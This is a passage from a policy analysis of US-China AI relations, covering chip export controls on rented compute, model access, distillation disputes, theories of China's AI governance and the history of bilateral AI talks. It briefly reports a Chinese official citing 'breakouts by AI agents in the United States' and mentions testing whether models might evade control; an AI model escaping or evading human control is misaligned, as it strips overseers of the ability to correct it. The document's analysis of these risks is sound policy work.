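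Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting computing power from data centers abroad. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether that covered a data center in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Companies interpreted it as allowing rentals, and chip imports to Southeast Asia rose sharply, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

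The rule of 16 November 2026 closes that gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power that US export rules use. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the terms reported in May, each approved Chinese company could have bought 100 times as many H200s.

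Companies can't easily avoid the rule by splitting up an order or using a middleman. Linked data centers count as one, and the limit also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It covers customers that train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data center's operator won't say who its customers are, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Operators must also get permission before they start using chips already in place to provide the restricted access, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

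Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the US government considers them more likely than most countries to pass chips on. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

The Commerce Department maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department's earlier advice on cloud computing was that supplying computing power fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that relied on that advice have reason to doubt that today's American rules will hold next year.

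Even US officials disagreed about the new rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured a less restrictive approach than Bessent. Asked about the dispute, Trump said there were two views, one of which was that "you don't want to insult China".

Gulf News reported that the new restrictions had slowed work on some Chinese models by early December. Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese labs would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, and Alibaba said it was training its next flagship model on its own.

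### Access to American models

Washington has also begun to control the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Around that time the administration was pressing American labs to limit foreign access to their best models on national security grounds, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese newspaper People's Daily warns against 'Iron Curtain' in world AI*.

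The direct effect on Chinese developers was probably small, since Anthropic already banned them from using its products. But the episode showed that the US government would treat access to models much as it treats access to chips. Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to its own best models.

The two countries are more directly at odds over distillation. In an April memo, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. The memo warned that the copies cost far less to make and lose the originals' safety protections. It didn't accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice.

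People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied in September that American companies also distill Chinese models. It accused Washington of "naked double standards" for calling the practice normal when Americans do it and an attack when Chinese companies do, according to The Straits Times' *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026). Distillation is a common way to make cheaper models, but the American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission and on a very large scale.

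This dispute could easily spread to the safety talks, because the memo makes a safety claim as well as a commercial one. If copied models lose their protections, distillation belongs on any agenda about misuse. But Beijing has reason to see its inclusion as an attempt to protect American companies.

Bessent again discussed competition and cooperation with China together in an interview on 20 November, just after returning from Shenzhen. He said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. He also described the presidents' agreement on military AI and said competition would not affect it. A government that sees its own lead as the best protection has less reason to accept joint limits.

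### What Beijing says it wants

China's clearest public statement of its terms is a People's Daily commentary of 1 June 2026, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*. The commentary welcomes the agreement to hold talks and cites the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. It then lists investment controls, limits on chip exports and rules on cloud computing as obstacles to cooperation, and says the world does not want an "AI iron curtain".

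Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), a newsletter item, treats the list as a set of conditions. The commentary itself is less definite. It calls for mutual respect and describes the restrictions as harmful, but it contains no threat to leave the talks if the restrictions remain. Five months later Washington restricted rented computing power, a measure close to the cloud rules on the list.

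Later statements followed the same pattern. In *AI for good* (2026), published in People's Daily on 25 June, Cui Yige accused some American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and obstructing cooperation despite the presidents' agreement. The September commentary on distillation also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" discussions. After the November rule, Beijing accused Washington of "economic coercion". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 4 December that abusing export controls and creating a "technological iron curtain" were unpopular.

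Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. These statements fit that view, since they criticize the restrictions but leave the talks open.

### The bargaining problem

US officials say export controls are not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times in November that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up", because the controls are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of either side's sincerity about the AI dialogue.

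Both positions are reasonable. If Washington eased its controls in return for Chinese safeguards, it would strengthen a rival's models in exchange for promises it could not check. Beijing would also learn that it can trade safeguards for concessions, and might hold back some that it would otherwise have adopted for its own benefit. But if Washington offers nothing, Beijing has no reason to do more than already suits it, and the talks can produce only steps that require very little of either side.

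McGuire would answer with more pressure. Pressure usually works because the other side can earn relief by giving way, and Washington has ruled out such relief. Pressure might still work if Beijing became more willing to accept limits once it no longer expected to catch up. Kimmel's nuclear comparison suggests otherwise, because China appears to be racing for nuclear parity with the United States rather than negotiating from behind. If it treats AI the same way, tighter controls would make it build faster and delay any agreement.

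Washington's position has also been less firm than it sounds. In May Trump first said that chip controls "didn't come up" with Xi, then said that they had and that "something could happen on that". The approvals for H200 purchases became public during the same visit. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that it is worth continuing to ask for looser controls. It is harder to say what would satisfy Beijing. The Fudan researchers doubt that China would accept conditional approvals in place of fair market access, so a modest American concession might gain little.

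Supporters of the talks would keep export controls out of them. Kimmel says the controls already have a place in the economic talks and should stay there. MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire, who wants agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI, treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Talks that don't seek a bargain can continue despite a deadlock over chips. This argument works for the narrow agenda, but not for anything that requires restraint. Trade and AI are also barely separate in practice, since Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead on both.

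### What the Shenzhen meeting shows

The November rule tested the claim that chip controls doom the talks. The administration released it hours before Trump left for Asia and scheduled it to take effect on 19 November, the day he was to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing still went ahead with the meeting, and Bessent came home with the agreement on military AI.

That is limited evidence against the strongest version of the prediction. China was hosting the wider APEC summit, and refusing to see the American president would have spoiled its own event. The rule had also done little harm yet. If it took effect on schedule, data centers that serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, more than a month after the trade truce runs out.

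The meeting may also have gone smoothly because the two sides avoided some difficult subjects. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. (Nvidia later reinstated him.) Before the summit, an official told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent planned to raise the matter in his own meetings. Afterwards, Bessent said Huang had not come up in his conversation with the Chinese, according to Mint.

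The Shenzhen summit does little to rebut the claim that the talks will decide nothing. The agreement on military AI is unwritten, and the International Business Times judged that the summit had produced few concrete results. But the rule weakens the claim that China is using the talks to escape controls, since Washington tightened the controls in the same week as the meeting. The talks will face a harder test when Chinese companies start losing large amounts of rented capacity, or if there is a crisis over Taiwan, the kind of dispute over which Beijing has suspended talks before.

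## Two explanations of China's AI governance: following the West, or following its own aims

How much a breakdown in the talks would matter depends partly on what drives China's AI governance. One explanation is that Chinese companies and regulators follow Western work closely and adopt much of it. The other is that China acts on the Communist Party's political and economic aims and takes mostly wording from foreign ideas.

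People on both sides of this argument draw on the work of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who traces Chinese AI rules to the people who first proposed them. He finds foreign ideas at many points in the process but thinks domestic interests decide the outcome.

### What Chinese readers see of the Western debate

Western arguments about AI safety reach China. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that all predict superhuman AI within a few years. *AI 2027* and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* each drew more than 20 Chinese pieces. The fellow estimates their readership at over a million.

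About 85% of the pieces took no position on the essay they described. The article treats this as serious and sympathetic engagement, but editors may have seen the essays as technology news. Editors cut the awkward parts. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, ran a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The originals are freely available in China, so the cuts were probably the editors' own choice.

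This evidence shows that people in China read the essays. The article relies on Sheehan's research to connect that reading to China's AI rules. The article reports little interest from the state itself. One state media outlet covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

### The routes into Chinese policy

The oldest route is a state system for collecting foreign science and technology information. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, trace its legal basis to 1958 and count some 100,000 open-source collectors, analysts and field operatives in it. *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* gives a lower figure of more than 60,000, which covers only open-source collectors and analysts. American agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting, while Chinese agencies turn to them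 first. The system helped China develop nuclear weapons, and the same people could collect testing methods and safety policies with little extra effort. Chinese regulators would then have access to this material, but they would still have to want it.

Chinese think tanks turn foreign material into advice. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, singles out Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance for its reports on the lessons of algorithm rules abroad. In May 2026 the think tank CICIR cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, to show how fast general-purpose AI was advancing, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When work began on China's first algorithm rules, some Chinese analysts hoped to watch the debate over the European Union's AI Act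 and learn from it. But the act moved too slowly, and Sheehan found that they saw having to go first as an added difficulty.

Standards committees matter because Chinese regulations often leave the details to them. In May, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that a new working group on AI safety standards had recently started under Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory has tested models for dangerous abilities with Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. British methods could therefore reach Chinese standards through Zhou. Sheehan also asked people involved in the 2025 version of TC260's risk framework about its stronger language on misuse and loss of control. They said the subjects were on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about them.

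Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, is the best-known bridging group. It explains Chinese policy to foreigners and helps Chinese labs apply foreign methods. In 2025 it worked with Zhou's laboratory on a framework for managing frontier risks that built on foreign practice. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia's annual report found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. American researchers took up the field earlier, so some of that growth probably reflects their influence. Chinese models also became more capable over those months, which would have raised the same questions for Chinese researchers.

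Scientists and advisers also meet, as when Kelly and colleagues visited China in April. That month the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a panel on extinction risk hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders, and several Chinese sites carried a commentary on the panel. Such exchanges had an audience in China before official talks began. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), leading Chinese computer scientists and policy advisers first expressed public concern about frontier AI around 2020. The US government has since made contact harder. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organizations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. Other contact remains legal, but unclear limits discourage it.

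Finally, Chinese laboratories study their American rivals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says they see themselves as "fast followers", expecting American labs to solve the hard problems of security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and planning to build on the results. Chorzempa is one of a dozen experts interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* applies the phrase "fast follow" to Beijing's AI strategy as a whole.

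Following the West in this way could make Chinese models less safe, because a lab that waits for someone else's solution has less reason to look for problems itself. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese labs' testing for frontier risks was nowhere near the level of American labs' testing. One reason is that Chinese labs already spend so much effort on the tests their government requires.

Chinese officials respond most visibly to American AI accidents and capabilities. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that a senior CAC official warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the breakouts by AI agents in the United States. The head of China's main security agency named recent OpenAI and Anthropic models when warning that AI could be used to attack critical infrastructure. Both officials could have drawn these conclusions from the incidents and models themselves, without reading American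 safety policies.

### Control, harness, govern

The domestic explanation starts from the order of China's AI regulations. Sheehan sees in it the same three steps Beijing had already followed with the internet, which he calls control, harness and govern.

| Phase | Aim | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Manage the effects on speech and politics | About 2012 to 2014: a crackdown on popular bloggers, with legal liability for posts that others shared 500 times | 2021 to 2023: rules on recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI |
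| Harness | Spread the technology through the economy | From 2014 or 2015: the Internet Plus campaign | After 2023: the AI+ campaign |
| Govern | Deal with wider social effects | Later: laws on cybersecurity and personal data, antitrust cases and a crackdown on technology companies | From April 2026: rules on human-like AI, aimed at addiction and harm to minors |

If the pattern holds, Beijing would have turned to AI's social effects about now regardless of what Western governments did. But the phases overlap. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms already protected workers scheduled by algorithms, after journalists and academics documented the conditions of food delivery drivers.

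Sheehan's 2023 study ranks the motives behind China's early AI rules. The first was to keep control of information, the second was to deal with AI's effects on Chinese people, and the third was to make China a leader in the technology. Leading the world in AI regulation was only a "nice-to-have". The rules' targets support this ranking. Recommendation algorithms were a minor subject in the international debate, and the Chinese regulation on them doesn't contain the term "artificial intelligence". It grew out of the party's anger in 2017 at ByteDance, whose news apps used algorithms to choose what people read.

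In Sheehan's account, foreign ideas play a limited role in China's AI governance. A proposal passes through a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world creates a problem, and party ideology defines what kind of problem it is. Scholars, companies and journalists then debate solutions, and ministries write the rules. Western papers and laws influence policy mainly during the debate, after the party has set the limits of what anyone can propose.

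Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), which Sheehan wrote with Scott Singer, explains when the rules tighten. The party asserts control when Chinese technology and the economy look strong, and relaxes when they look weak. Their history has four periods:

- 2017 to early 2020: heavy investment and few rules.
- 2020 to late 2022: a crackdown on technology companies.
- Late 2022 to early 2025: looser regulation while China tried to catch up.
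- Since early 2025: an uncertain period in which confidence in Chinese AI is high but the economy is weak.

The generative AI rules of 2023 are an example of this process. In April the CAC published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is practically impossible for a model trained on millions of websites. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. The main actors were all Chinese, but much of the pressure came from America. ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, and US chip controls threatened to keep it there. The United States influenced Chinese regulation here as a competitor, without offering a rule to copy.

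Sheehan's three-step pattern puts the 2023 rules at the end of the control phase, while the Carnegie paper treats them as part of a loosening. Either reading is defensible, because the final rules still required extensive political tests. But a theory of cycles is hard to disprove if the same event can count as either tightening or loosening.

Concern about jobs more clearly has a domestic cause. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that in early 2024 Sheehan asked about a dozen influential Chinese policy people to rank seven AI risks, and they put employment sixth. In a similar exercise in early 2026, it came second, almost level with misinformation. Several of Sheehan's contacts independently traced the change to a 2024 dispute in Wuhan, which spread across social media after a taxi company publicly complained that Baidu's robotaxis were taking drivers' livelihoods. TC260's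 framework also changed, from describing AI's effect on work in vague, mild terms in 2024 to warning of a significant fall in demand for traditional labor in 2025. Sheehan's sample is tiny, but the sequence of events is clear, and none of the events came from the West.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project makes the sharpest objection to the idea that China is following the West. He thinks Western researchers mistake shared vocabulary for shared concerns. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included red-teaming. Ten of them also contributed to the national standard in which "safety" testing starts with political content. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so when the companies signed, they knew what Chinese regulators meant by the words.

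This doesn't prove that the companies ignore other dangers. Two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, so at least some of the people involved know both meanings.

### Four things a resemblance can mean

Chinese and Western documents on AI often look alike. A Chinese text that resembles a Western one could be a copy, a selective borrowing, an independent answer to the same problem, or a display for foreigners, and each of these leaves different evidence.

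Copying is easiest to detect in details that could easily have been different. Two countries may independently decide to test whether models can help with biological weapons, but they are unlikely to choose the same arbitrary threshold or make the same drafting error by chance. A copied rule should also appear after the original and change when the original changes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of Inspect is a clear case of copying a tool, because the software came from Britain. But a laboratory can use foreign software to study questions it chooses itself.

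If China is responding to the same technology independently, its rules should have a Chinese trigger and a timetable that doesn't depend on foreign decisions. China finished its deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't have been a reaction to it. They used the term "deep synthesis", which Tencent had promoted as a less alarming name for deepfakes and which was absent from the debate abroad. Dates alone can mislead, since a Chinese committee may have been following a Western debate for years before either side passed a law. Drafts, lobbying records and interviews with the drafters are the best evidence of whether a rule was developed independently.

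If China's AI governance is presentation for foreign audiences, its institutions should be active abroad and weak at home. CnAISDA launched at the Paris AI summit, and when AI Frontiers examined it in 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) interprets Chinese diplomacy on AI at the United Nations similarly. A budget, technical staff and power to inspect Chinese companies would be evidence that CnAISDA had become more than a display. The binding rules on algorithms and chatbots are hard to explain as presentation for foreigners, because complying takes Chinese companies time and money and few foreigners were watching.

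If China borrows selectively from the West, what it leaves out should match its interests. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds good reason to think that Chinese companies' December 2024 commitments drew directly on those AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier, and some of the language is identical. But the Chinese version left out the red lines that companies promise not to cross, which were the central feature of the Seoul text. It also added a clause on open-source models, an area where Chinese companies are strong. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to reassure its technology industry.

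Singer also says that an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can present it as Chinese in origin, so Beijing tends to issue a domestic version in the party's own terms before joining an international one. For example, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. This habit makes borrowing harder to see, because a researcher who compared only dates and wording might conclude that China developed its position independently.

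Selective borrowing probably explains the most about company commitments and technical standards, which visibly follow foreign examples but leave parts of them out. It explains much less about the binding rules, most of which began as responses to political or social problems in China.

### If the West slows down

The closest thing to a test of whether China would match Western restraint came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models. In it, he also asked the US government to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation. China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering". Experts quoted in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* saw it as an attempt to hold China back, and one predicted that no company would slow down.

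In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) think the official response was mostly about how Amodei had described China. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also said that safety might require a slower pace. The Chinese press covered some of those statements, but the government did not respond. Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism among Chinese technical and policy people about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work. They also heard privately from a few influential advisers who were interested in the idea.

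Private interest does not amount to a policy, and public statements have hardly softened. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). According to Chan, this is because Chinese companies and policymakers think that AI able to improve itself rapidly is still a long way off, so they see no emergency that would justify giving up the chance to catch up.

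The episode fits the domestic explanation better, but China was reacting only to a proposal for a coordinated slowdown. An actual slowdown could affect China even if Beijing rejected it. If Chinese labs are fast followers, they would have fewer new American methods and models to learn from. They would also have time to close the gap with American labs, as Washington fears.

China is more likely to match American labs' safeguards than to match a slowdown. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is far less of a burden than delaying it, and it protects China as well as everyone else. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. In the week after Amodei's essay, China published a third version of its risk framework, which covers autonomous agents and the possibility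 of self-improving AI. On both explanations, there is a fair chance that China will adopt a safeguard if an American lab shows it to be inexpensive and effective, but little reason to expect China to join an American lab in a pause.

### If the West deregulates

In 2025, while the Trump administration turned away from AI safety, China launched CnAISDA and strengthened the passages on misuse and loss of control in its framework. This is good evidence that Chinese regulators don't imitate the US government, as they would otherwise have moved towards weaker rules too. They may still follow Western scientists and companies, who kept issuing warnings throughout the year.

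The longer record also suggests that China follows its own aims. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, notes that for four years China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules. Before release, a public chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a set of sensitive questions. At first some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. China still largely caught up with the United States over the same period, though Sheehan credits its researchers and companies and thinks American firms have since regained some of their lead. American deregulation gives Beijing no reason to drop its political tests, because their purpose has no counterpart in American law.

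Voluntary testing is more vulnerable. Chinese rules deal mainly with content and social effects, so a Chinese lab that tests whether its models could help someone make bioweapons, or might evade control, does so largely by choice. If its American rivals, the obvious standard of comparison, tested less, a Chinese lab under pressure to catch up would find it easier to stop. Beijing loosened its rules in 2023 when it felt that it had fallen behind, so a sudden American advance in capability might weaken Chinese safeguards more than any change in American law.

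### What talks add to watching

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) sees talks as valuable because they help each side learn what it can't easily observe from outside. American and Chinese specialists could compare emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities, including some that neither country has published. They could also judge how well the other side understands a risk. An American has no reason to accept a Chinese official's assurance that Beijing takes a danger "very seriously", but a few hours of questions will often show whether anyone has thought about it. Sheehan expects that without such contact, leaders in both countries will assume the other is ignoring safety to win.

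If China is following the West, dialogue mainly speeds up changes that would happen anyway. Dialogue matters more if China is pursuing its own aims, because American negotiators need to know which risks Beijing already wants to reduce. Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety measures for chips, since a government that makes its systems safer as a favor to someone else is unlikely to do it well.

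Talks could also correct distortions in what each audience reads. Chinese technology media largely left out the criticism of the Communist Party when they relayed Amodei's January essay. In September, state media focused on the criticism and paid little attention to the proposal. A Chinese reader of either version would have a poor idea of how Amodei connects the criticism and the proposal.

The United States may gain more from such meetings than China does, because it follows Chinese work less closely than China follows American work. Hannas and Chang at CSET describe American monitoring of foreign science as fragmentary and too reliant on secret information, and they recommend a national center for it. Sheehan adds that Chinese policy advisers readily adapt good ideas from the United States, while Americans often misunderstand how Chinese regulation works. A Chinese regulator could explain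 how companies register and test their models under a system that has operated for four years and that few American officials have studied.

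## What the talks of 2023 to 2025 produced, and why they stopped

The United States proposed the first official talks on AI. Julian Gewirtz, the former Biden adviser, told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder". They resented US export controls and disliked holding such a conversation while competition over AI was intensifying. American officials kept raising the idea, including in talks between National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, and Beijing eventually agreed. Gewirtz thinks Chinese officials realised that the world expected the two leading AI powers to show leadership, and that they would give up little by agreeing. This is an American's reading of Chinese motives, but if it is right, Beijing had little reason to work to keep the talks going later.

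At Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House said they had agreed on the need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks", while Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the talks without mentioning safety. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment called the agreement a "modest deliverable", since neither government explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

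### Geneva, May 2024

Officials took six months to arrange the meeting, which they held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, led the American side with Seth Center, then the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a Chinese delegation drawn from more agencies, including the CAC, the ministries responsible for science and for industry, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

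Before the Geneva talks, a US official said the two sides would exchange views on technical risks, especially those of advanced systems, and would not aim for "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The official would not comment on whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

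Afterwards both governments called the discussion constructive, but each recorded a complaint that the other left out. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout records China's objection to US restrictions on China's AI industry. CGTN's English report, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), calls this objection a "solemn position", while the newsletter Geopolitechs translates it as a "stern stance".

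The two sides also differed on who should write international rules. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. The Americans spoke of building a global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and did not mention the UN. Neither government announced another meeting. The talks ended without a joint statement or any concrete decision, as China-US Focus had expected in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

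Later accounts disagree about why the meeting achieved so little. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between Washington's technical experts and Beijing's political and foreign policy officials, and say the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that both sides had the same weakness, because diplomats and White House staff ran the talks and neither government had a body with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

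The delegation lists fit the Asia Society's account better. Chhabra and Center held policy posts, and the Chinese delegation included officials from the agencies that regulate AI. A list of agencies doesn't show how much each official knew, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple contrast between American engineers and Chinese diplomats. Beijing's choice of Yang to lead its delegation may matter more. Yang's department manages relations with the United States as a whole, so it is unsurprising that the Chinese side raised the wider dispute over technology.

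Beijing agreed to a second round of AI talks when Sullivan visited Wang in August 2024. The two sides set no date, agreeing only to hold the round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Wang also told Sullivan to end the "suppression" of Chinese trade and technology, so Beijing was willing to continue the AI talks despite that grievance. The US presidential election was ten weeks away, and both governments had reason to wait for the result. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

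### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's English version, published by its Ministry of Commerce as *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same wording, except that the leaders "stressed" the need. The Chinese text, by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, is slightly ambiguous and could also mean that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons.

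The two readouts have little else in common on AI risk. In the American version, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI. The Chinese version omits these points and otherwise includes only a general commitment to international cooperation and AI for good.

The nuclear sentence doesn't define human control, which could mean a leader's considered judgment or a hurried approval of a machine's recommendation. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the early-warning and intelligence systems that would inform that decision. It provides no way to check compliance. The red lines that Sun Chenghao proposed in 2026 would begin to fill these gaps.

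Sullivan didn't claim much more for it. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

The statement added no new commitment for the United States, but it was a new public position for China. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had pointed out that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use and that China's military had not. He called the principle "a low bar to clear", as Keaten reported in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). A reporter reminded Sullivan that Beijing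 had refused to join a similar statement at a conference in Seoul only months earlier, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did.

It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear agreement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* states that the May talks "produced" it, and the White House readout gives this some support by describing the leaders as building on the AI dialogue. But neither government's account of Geneva mentions nuclear weapons, and Sullivan and Wang also met between the talks and the agreement. Geneva probably helped by making AI a normal subject for the two governments to discuss, though the evidence doesn't show that officials worked out the nuclear language there.

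Framing the Lima agreement as an AI issue may have mattered more than the AI meeting. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any such talks. Beijing could address nuclear weapons in a sentence about AI without discussing the size of its arsenal.

In June 2026 the Asia Society still considered the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that it was never a formal agreement. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. That may help explain why it outlasted the talks, since neither government needed a working dialogue to keep to it.

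### The gap from 2024 to 2026

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether the incoming administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the AI agreement. "No, obviously not", Sullivan said. Analysts at RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned just after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

Neither government needed to announce a suspension, because no meeting was scheduled. According to Gewirtz, mockery of AI safety by officials including Vice President JD Vance made a dialogue with China a "non-starter". Gewirtz had served the previous president and is not a neutral source, but other evidence is consistent with this account. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to govern AI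 centrally, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Kratsios was objecting to global institutions rather than bilateral talks, but an administration with those views was unlikely to seek either.

The Asia Society offers a less political explanation. It argues that the Geneva channel ended with the change of government mainly because it depended on White House and diplomatic staff and had no permanent technical body to continue it. The State Department envoy's post also ended in the transition. A standing group of specialists might well have kept up some contact. But by June 2026 the two governments had agreed to resume talks, even though the Asia Society says both still lacked such a body. That suggests the lack of interest in Washington was the larger obstacle.

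In 2025 China promoted other forums, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization in July and continuing to argue for a central UN role. When Xi met Trump in Busan on 30 October, he said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. He didn't elaborate, and the American side did not acknowledge that AI had come up. AI Safety in China took the remark as a possible sign that Beijing wanted to continue the dialogue.

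One phrase from a leader is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two countries' positions had partly reversed since 2023, when Washington pushed the subject and Beijing was reluctant to discuss it. China was now at least willing to mention it, while the United States was silent.

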